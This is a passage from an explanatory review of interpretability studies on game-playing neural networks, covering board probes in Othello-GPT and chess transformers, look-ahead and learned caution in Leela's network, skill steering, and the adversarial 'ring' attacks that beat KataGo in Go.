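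Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Their best method's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its later layers drift away from human concepts towards "alien representations".

The measurements support a more modest conclusion. The linear probes used by Lomasov and colleagues read only the part of each layer from which the network predicts its move, so a theme could have faded from that part by layer 15 and survived elsewhere in the layer. Another probe read the whole layer but did worse throughout, perhaps because 1,500 positions were too few to train it. The drop on Chess960 could also come from the probe rather than the network, because the probe was trained on ordinary chess. Lomasov and colleagues did not probe for value, so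 their results don't show that value information replaces the fading themes.

### Networks that see only the moves

Board facts are unsurprising in the early layers of a network that receives the board as input, but a network given only a list of moves has to compute the position from them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Neither received the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning.

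They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error in the best layer.

| Network | Top move is illegal | Linear probe error | Non-linear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

If the non-linear probe were working out the board for itself, it should have done just as well on the untrained network.

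The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label pieces "black" or "white", while the network linearly encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probe accuracy on the network trained on random games rose from 75% to 99.6%. This encoding suits a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the same rule then gives the legal moves for either side.

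Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a direction to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.1 with it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Li and colleagues used a more complicated editing method, which worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. These results show that the network uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

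Even in this network, board facts don't always appear before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onward, where the network had identified all the legal moves at least one layer before a probe could read the full board. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the moves it predicted in these positions.

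This network is good evidence that training can produce clear, editable facts, but it provides little evidence about whether those facts are kept separate from evaluation. It was trained on random games in which nobody was trying to win, so its training did not require it to judge who was ahead.

### Does learning to play well discard the board?

The network trained on championship games represents the board less accurately, with errors on 9.4% of squares instead of 1.7%. gwern reads this as an example of how training to win affects knowledge, since a perfect player's model only needs to be value equivalent to the real game. gwern imagines a version of Othello with a button on the first turn that wins immediately. A perfect agent would learn to press the button and learn nothing else about Othello. Turner doubts that we can learn much about real networks from the case of perfect play, since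 their training usually stops well before they reach it.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the network trained on random games saw about 180 times as many games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship data set was too small. A fair comparison would train both networks on the same number of games.

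The illegal moves also point to a shortage of data. The network's top choice was illegal in about one position in 20, so it was missing information that it needed for its own task, not just information it could do without. The network was also trained to imitate experts, not to win, so its training never rewarded the kind of shortcut that gwern describes.

Li and colleagues have evidence that predicting expert moves draws on more of the board than predicting moves in random games. They changed one square at a time in each network's internal representation of the board and measured the effect on its preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games.

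*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven different language models trained on Othello moves all learned the layout of the board. The result therefore does not depend on one type of network, but it doesn't explain why the championship network did worse.

### Editing the position and the player's skill

Karvonen repeated the experiment in chess with far more human games. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

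So a network can learn the board very accurately from the games of people trying to win. This supports the explanation based on data, though Lichess players also make many bad moves, which the network has to predict too.

Knowing how good a player is helps predict their next move. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. In the 16-layer network, the board was easiest to read at layer 12 and skill at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and the player's skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate near the end to choose among possible moves.

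He tested both by steering. For the board, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. He then checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. The share of legal moves rose from 41% to 92%. In one example, the edit also made other pawns harder for the probe to read.

To get a direction for skill, he averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages. The table shows how the 16-layer network scored against Stockfish's weakest setting.

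| Start of game | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After 20 random moves, a game looks as if weak players had played it, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak play. The network then predicts weak moves, but adding the skill direction restores much of its usual strength.

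When Karvonen steered the network's skill, more than 98% of its moves remained legal, so how well it played changed while its knowledge of the position stayed largely intact. But an estimate of skill is a fact about the players, not a judgement of who will win. Steering it is similar to setting KataGo or Leela to assume a stronger or weaker player. Subtracting the skill direction makes the network imitate a weak chess player rather than play to lose. Playing to lose would mean trying to give away its pieces or get mated, which also takes skill.

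### From pieces to value in Leela's network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a strong chess network so far. It examines BT4, one of Leela's networks, which solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search. BT4 has 15 layers, numbered from 0 to 14, and keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has an *attention* step, which moves information between squares, and a second step, which transforms each square's list separately.

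A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, Lin and colleagues trained substitutes that imitate each step using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute for the second step is called a *transcoder*. If $x$ is the list going into the step, the transcoder computes

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

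Here $z$ has 16,384 entries, one per feature. Top-$K$ keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero, and $\hat{y}$ approximates the original step's output. A similar *sparse attention module* approximates the attention step, and its features also show which square the information came from. In some layers, these approximations account for little more than 60% of the variation in the original output.

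Lin and colleagues then looked at where certain features were active, guessed what each one represented and wrote the guess as a rule. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active.

| Layer | Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
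| 0 | One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| 5 | A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| 6 | A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 13 | Where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14 | The target square of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
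| 14 | Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| 14 | Every square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The features at the top of the table represent pieces, and those at the bottom represent a move and a judgement of the whole position. Unlike the others, the two value features don't mark anything in particular on the board. When BT4 predicts a clear win or loss, the corresponding feature tends to be active across all 64 squares.

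This order supports only limited conclusions, because Lin and colleagues selected about 20 features for their table from the nearly half a million in BT4's substitutes. The table can't show whether layer 14 also has features for knights and pawns, or whether some feature in layer 4 already tracks who is winning. Tactical features also appear before the middle layers, including one for mate threats in layer 1. That feature has low recall, so it detects only a small share of such threats, and other features may detect the rest.

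The value features also match the network's own predictions, not game results or a stronger engine's evaluations. Layer 14 is the last layer before the heads, so it has to carry the information that the value head needs. When Lin and colleagues changed features to test their effects, they measured move probabilities and other features, but not the predicted value. We therefore know that these two features accompany a high or low predicted value, but not that they cause it.

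### A missed mate in one

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White's queen on h3 can take the pawn on h7 with checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

The mate works only if the bishop protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Subtracting twice their usual contribution lowered it to 0.7%, though this does more than remove the information and may disturb other things.

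The mate also requires that no black piece can recapture. Black has a rook on f7, but its own knight on g7 blocks the way to h7. A feature for squares that the rook defends was correctly active on g7 and not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too. The probability of capturing with the queen fell to 9.3%, which makes sense because the move would then lose the queen instead of giving mate. As in Othello-GPT, changing the network's representation of a board fact changed its choice of move in the right direction.

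A third edit is harder to explain. White's pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but removing it from the board raised the mate's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and deleting the layer-0 feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%, so the network played better without this correct information about the board.

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the pawn protects White's queen on h3, and that BT4 gives too much weight to this kind of security. Deleting the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, and even more strongly, the mate's probability rose by only 3.6 percentage points of the total rise of about 62, so most of the pawn's effect must come through something other than the queen-exchange feature.

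### Why an order is not a separation

A network must receive a position as input before it can evaluate it, so some order from facts to value is guaranteed, however tangled the computation in between.

A network trained to take the last stone in the stone game could hold the number of stones in its first layer, only whether that number is a multiple of three in its second, and the value in its third. The facts and the value would then be in separate layers. If the goal were reversed, the network would have to distinguish 1, 4 and 7 stones, which now lose, from 2, 5 and 8, which still win. The second layer treats all six numbers alike because the original goal never required it to distinguish them. Replacing the third layer wouldn't fix this, so the new value would have to be computed from the first layer.

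The middle layers of a chess network may have the same problem. A feature that detects a knight would be just as useful for playing losing chess, but a feature that detects checkmate would not, because losing chess has no checkmate. "The player's pawn can capture this piece" is still a fact in losing chess, where captures are compulsory, but a network trained on ordinary chess may represent such captures only where they affect who wins. Many of the features between the pieces and the value are facts that training selected because they help to predict results or good moves under one goal.

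Unlike the imaginary network, AlphaZero's trunk has residual blocks that carry their input forward, so facts from early layers can persist alongside later judgements. The plain difference in piece counts evidently does persist. Stockfish's terms for threats and material may not, or they may persist in a form that the probes did not detect.

Researchers could test this by keeping the first few layers of a chess network fixed and training new later layers for losing chess. If the result played as well as a network trained for losing chess from the start, the fixed layers would hold knowledge that serves both goals. Repeating the test with more layers fixed each time would show how far into the network that knowledge extends. None of these studies tried it. Their edits changed where the pieces stood, which squares they defended or how strong the player was, and the networks often adjusted their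 moves to suit, but no edit changed what counted as winning.

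## Look-ahead, move preferences and value inside one chess network

Even without search, Leela's network solves puzzles in which the right first move makes sense only because of a later one. In three successive papers, researchers have examined how one version of the network represents future moves, how it comes to prefer one move, and how that preference compares with its estimate of the result. This version has 15 layers and uses a list of 768 numbers for each square. It is older and smaller than BT4, the network that Lin and colleagues studied.

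### Finding a future move on its own square

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, because simple rules of thumb are least likely to be enough for those puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

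If the network looks ahead to the rook move, it must hold information about that move somewhere. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be on h4, where the rook lands, and tested this by activation patching. They made small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

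They measured the damage in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right first move. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

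The information then has to reach the square of the first move, where the network uses it. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares, and each head gives a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. One head, L12H12, often gives its largest weight to the link from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set that weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

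They also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses such heads to compute what the piece could do from its future square. A probe given the first move's target square predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

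The piece-movement heads contain knowledge that could also apply to other games, such as losing chess, where a knight moves the same way. But the probe decodes the best third move, which is best only if White wants to give checkmate. Look-ahead in this network therefore combines facts about how pieces move with a judgement about which continuation is worth considering.

### How far ahead the network looks

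*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe predicted the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but better than it did from a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect's size depended on where the pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent had answered each of the player's first two moves on the same square, as in a series of captures. It almost vanished when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

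The attention head L12H12 carries information back from the fifth move as well as the third. It matters most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active in other puzzles. This suggests that some of the network's look-ahead is specialised for checkmate.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two lines. However, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no clear direct effect, even though probes could decode those replies and an ordinary chess search depends heavily on them. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

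### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network gets right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, turned to its failures. They read a move out of every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remained through the usual policy head. In a tournament between these cut-down networks, each playing its top move, the ratings included:

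| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The full network is by far the strongest, but it loses some solutions that earlier layers found. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using filters much like Jenner's. In one, Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4 with check. The sacrifice had a probability of 88% after layer 10, 61% after layer 13 and 12% in the final output. The network's top choice was a different rook check, which keeps the rook but leads only to a roughly equal position.

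The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the final step, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it.

The same look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. This doesn't prove that look-ahead produced the lost solutions, since an earlier layer might have found a sacrifice by a simpler method.

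To check, Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the single link in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second head raised this to 44.4%. So look-ahead was necessary for a substantial share of the lost solutions, and possibly for more, because the same information may travel by other routes.

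### Measuring a preference for safe moves

The lost solutions suggested that the last layers favour caution. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For a term $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s'_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $s'_m$ is the position after legal move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the policy read from layer $\ell$ gives to $m$. The result is the average change in the term if someone picked moves with these probabilities.

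Suppose there are three legal moves. A sacrifice lowers the player's king-safety score by 40 hundredths of a pawn, a quiet move raises it by 20, and a third move leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has a preference of $-28 + 4 = -24$. A later layer that gives them 20%, 70% and 10% has a preference of $-8 + 14 = +6$, so its favoured moves tend to make the king safer. This formula measures whether a layer's favoured moves improve king safety, whereas a probe would test whether the layer contains information about it.

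Sandmann and colleagues applied the formula to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. But good moves are often safe moves, and later layers choose much stronger moves, so this shift alone does not show that caution caused the mistakes.

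### Steering against caution

For a causal test, they calculated how to change the activations in each layer so as to increase the full network's preference for a given term. Averaging over positions gave one direction, $\hat v$, for each term and layer. They then added a multiple of it to the numbers for every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat v$$

where $h$ is a square's original list of numbers, $\bar n$ is the average length of such lists in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference.

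The most effective change, made at layer 13, reduced the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength of the change on one half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. With the strength fixed at $\alpha = -0.5$, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 also in the general set.

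Random directions helped much less. The threat term might simply mark captures and checks, in which case steering with it would make the network play more of them regardless of the danger. Terms that better identified captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves did tend to steer better. But three of the four safety terms, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicts.

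Caution therefore causes many of these mistakes, but with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover lost solutions. The higher puzzle score is not evidence that the steered network plays better chess overall. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a network that sacrifices more readily will do better on puzzles, but it may do worse in ordinary positions, where giving up a piece is usually a mistake.

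### What the training target would have been

The policy head's caution about these sacrifices does not seem to come from the search it learns from. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Had these positions come up in training, they would have pushed the policy strongly towards the solution.

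In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was. The final layer still improves play overall, raising Elo from 1,670 to 2,268. Caution is probably a good general rule that the network also applies to rare positions where caution is wrong.

Search can correct the mistake during play, but this takes extra computation. This table shows how often the engine chose the right first move in forgotten puzzles when it took its policy from the final layer or from layer 13. The value head always used the full network.

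| Search budget (positions) | Final layer's policy | Layer 13's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

### The value head gets a later board

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. This doesn't necessarily mean that one part of the network encoded the answer and another part didn't use it.

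A similar gap appears between the two players that Monroe and colleagues built from a newer Leela network, one following the policy head and the other picking the move with the best predicted result. The value player is also better at puzzles:

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| Value | 2,466 | 97.2% |

In an older type of Leela network, the gap on puzzles was wider, at 82.1% against 92.5%.

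Both comparisons unfairly favor the value head. The policy head has to choose a move from the current board, while the value head evaluates the board after each legal move. The value player therefore gets one step of look-ahead from the rules of the game, plus another full pass through the network to process the result. It also needs about 20 times as much computation, because it runs the network once for every legal move.

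The rook sacrifice on g4 shows how much that step matters. Before the move, the value head gave Black a 4.5% chance of winning. After the sacrifice it gave 97.9%, and after the check that the policy preferred, 0.8%. The averages follow the same pattern:

| Puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | After the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

When the policy and value heads are both given the puzzle position itself, both miss the win. Sandmann and colleagues tested how closely the heads agree by averaging the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In forgotten puzzles, this gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the right move, which the policy still gave an average probability of 16.9%.

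The value head's low estimate is also a mistake. The value head learned from the results of games in which a search chose the moves, and that search nearly always finds these solutions, so an accurate estimate would have been much closer to a win.

Sandmann and colleagues' choice of puzzles also favours the value head. They kept only puzzles where, after the correct first move, the network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. A network that can find the rest of the line is more likely to evaluate the position as winning. Without this filter, the 97.0% figure would probably be lower.

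### Evaluation in more than one place

The layer-by-layer readings and the steering experiment avoid the problem of the later board because each concerns the network's choice in a single position, before anyone applies the rules. They show that the last layers change the ranking of moves in a consistent direction, and that researchers can shift the ranking back.

That ranking is a form of evaluation. The policy head computes it directly from the trunk's output, without using the value head. Leela therefore evaluates in at least two ways, by estimating the result of the game and by applying learned preferences about which kinds of move tend to be good.

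Giving Leela a new goal would mean dealing with both the policy and the value head. If only the value head were replaced, the search would still begin with the moves the old policy rates highly. Even with the original value head, which usually recognises the solution one move later, the engine missed 46% of forgotten puzzles when it could search only eight positions. The old policy would probably be a much greater obstacle to a very different goal, such as losing.

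These results don't show that caution affects only the policy. The steering changed the trunk, which feeds both heads, and the same caution might explain the value head's low estimates in forgotten puzzles. Recording both heads' outputs during steering would help distinguish a preference about moves from a misjudgement of the position.

The network's caution also falls short of being a separate goal. As in the dispute over AlphaZero, evidence of a separate goal would be a program that consistently favours something even when it predicts that doing so will lose. Forgotten puzzles come close, because the network's mistakes consistently favour safe moves. But the network predicts a win for the right move only when it evaluates the position after that move, and when a search supplies that position, the engine nearly always abandons the safe move. We would expect this if caution were a rule of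 thumb for winning.

### Changing the level of play through an input

Maia-3 is a family of networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Each network receives the two players' ratings along with the board, and changing those ratings is a gentler way to change its behaviour than steering. The largest version correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a test set of fast online games.

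The network represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play:

$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

A rating of 700 gives a mixture that is 86% weak, and a rating of 2,500 gives one that is 50% weak. The network adds this mixture to every square's input.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, took a medium-sized version with eight layers, kept its weights fixed and raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 in steps of 100. Each test position contained a *fork*, here a move that attacks the enemy king and queen at once. In each position, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the fork's score changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting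 each head by the size of its change, to find the typical depth of the heads that affect the fork's score.

In positions where the fork was always the network's top choice, this depth increased with each step up in rating. Over the whole rating range, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by a little over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential, and at 2,500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. One of these two heads links squares that are a knight's move apart.

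The network also became less likely to blunder. Litman tracked the most probable move that leaves a piece free to capture. Its probability fell by more than half in positions with pawn, knight and rook forks, and by a third in those with bishop forks. The heads that influence these blunders also moved deeper into the network, so growing confidence in a good move does not fully explain the shift.

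A fixed set of weights can therefore contain abilities that the network barely uses at one setting and relies on at another. Removing a head measures only how much the network's output depends on it, so it can't show whether the two deeper heads compute more at high ratings or later steps rely more on the same computation.

Like Karvonen's skill direction, the rating changes how well the network plays but not the goal of the players it imitates. The rating has this effect because the training games came from people at many levels, nearly all of them trying to win. For an input to select the goal, the training data would have to include games played for each goal.

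## What the mistakes of Go networks show

When a Go network is wrong about who is winning, it may represent the position incorrectly, or it may represent the position correctly but evaluate it incorrectly. Two well-studied weaknesses of Go programs help distinguish these errors, because both involve facts that a human player can check by looking at the board.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The empty points that a player surrounds are *territory*. A player who loses a large group also loses the territory around it, so which groups survive often decides who wins.

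### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

A *ladder* is a forced chase. The defender's group has one liberty left, so the defender adds a stone to gain a second. The attacker fills one of the two, leaving the group with one again. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. If one of the defender's stones already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. Whether a ladder works can therefore depend on a single stone, called a ladder breaker, on the far side of the board.

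In 2023 Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders. Its network has 40 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 256 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Du made 50 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair had the same ladder, but only one had a breaker. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability (geometric mean) of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

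Du then used activation patching, copying channel 118 in the first five blocks from the board with a breaker to the board without one. This produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, which would lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%. Information can travel only two points in each direction per block, so the breaker can't affect a distant move immediately. Channel 118 responded to the breaker almost as soon as this limit allowed.

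When Du moved one stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel therefore seems to store a fact about the stones rather than an evaluation of the ladder. Later blocks must combine that fact with other information to choose a move.

This is a clear but narrow example of a fact with its own place in a network. Channel 118 handles ladders that run in one diagonal direction, and the other directions appear to have their own channels. From the sixth block on, the computation is spread over much of the network. Du also measured only move probabilities, so we don't know how the edit affects the value head.

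Leela Zero also had not learned a general rule for ladders. Du used ladders of only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Long ladders are rare in the training games because both players can see how a ladder will end and so rarely play it out.

### A doomed ring that looks safe

KataGo's best-known weakness involves an even rarer shape. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo in almost every game.

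The adversary first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary slowly encloses from outside and captures. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring until the adversary's move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

Throughout most of these games, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and this confidence often collapses only one move before the capture. Before KataGo makes its decisive mistake, a high estimate is correct assuming perfect play, but too high for KataGo because it is about to miss the move that would save the ring. After the mistake, the estimate is wrong for any player because no move can save the ring.

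Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### How far more search helps

The table shows how the adversary did as Wang and colleagues gave the same KataGo network more search.

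| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

To see what the extra search does, the team's expert looked at ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier, weaker adversary while using 1,600 visits per move. The expert picked out the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

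The final adversary had trained against deeper searches, and its traps took more moves to play out. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's wins. The expert also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and had it search each position with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. As gwern argued about AlphaZero, a long enough search would reach the capture and correct the estimate, but in these positions such a search would take too much computation to be practical.

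### Why a ring causes trouble

Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis about the cause from David Wu, KataGo's creator. KataGo's layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, so the network could measure a group's safety by keeping a running total of liberties from one stone to the next. The count stops at the end of a line of stones but can keep going around a ring, so a ring with six liberties might count as having 12 after two laps and 18 after three. Large rings are rare in normal games, so the method nearly always works and training seldom corrects it.

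Miscounted liberties are probably not the whole explanation, because hand-written code already gives KataGo's network liberty counts as inputs to prevent this kind of mistake. Wu has suggested looking at eyes instead. If the network counted one eye twice going around the ring, the group would appear to have two eyes and therefore to be safe, whatever surrounded it.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed on one and broken on the other. The two boards had the same best moves and the same living and dead groups, and their scores differed by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated them very differently.

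Two or three of the 256 channels in the network's layer 26 differed between the two positions across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. These channels did not stand out in a pair where the ring was already broken on both boards.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of games when they used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when they used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

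Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had seen many more ring positions, and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can connect distant parts of the board directly. New ring attacks worked against all of them:

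| Network | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result is evidence against Wu's explanation, or at least against the idea that passing information between neighbours is the only cause. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11×11 board, where the distances are short. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead, because a program that only plays against itself may never learn to build or attack large rings. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

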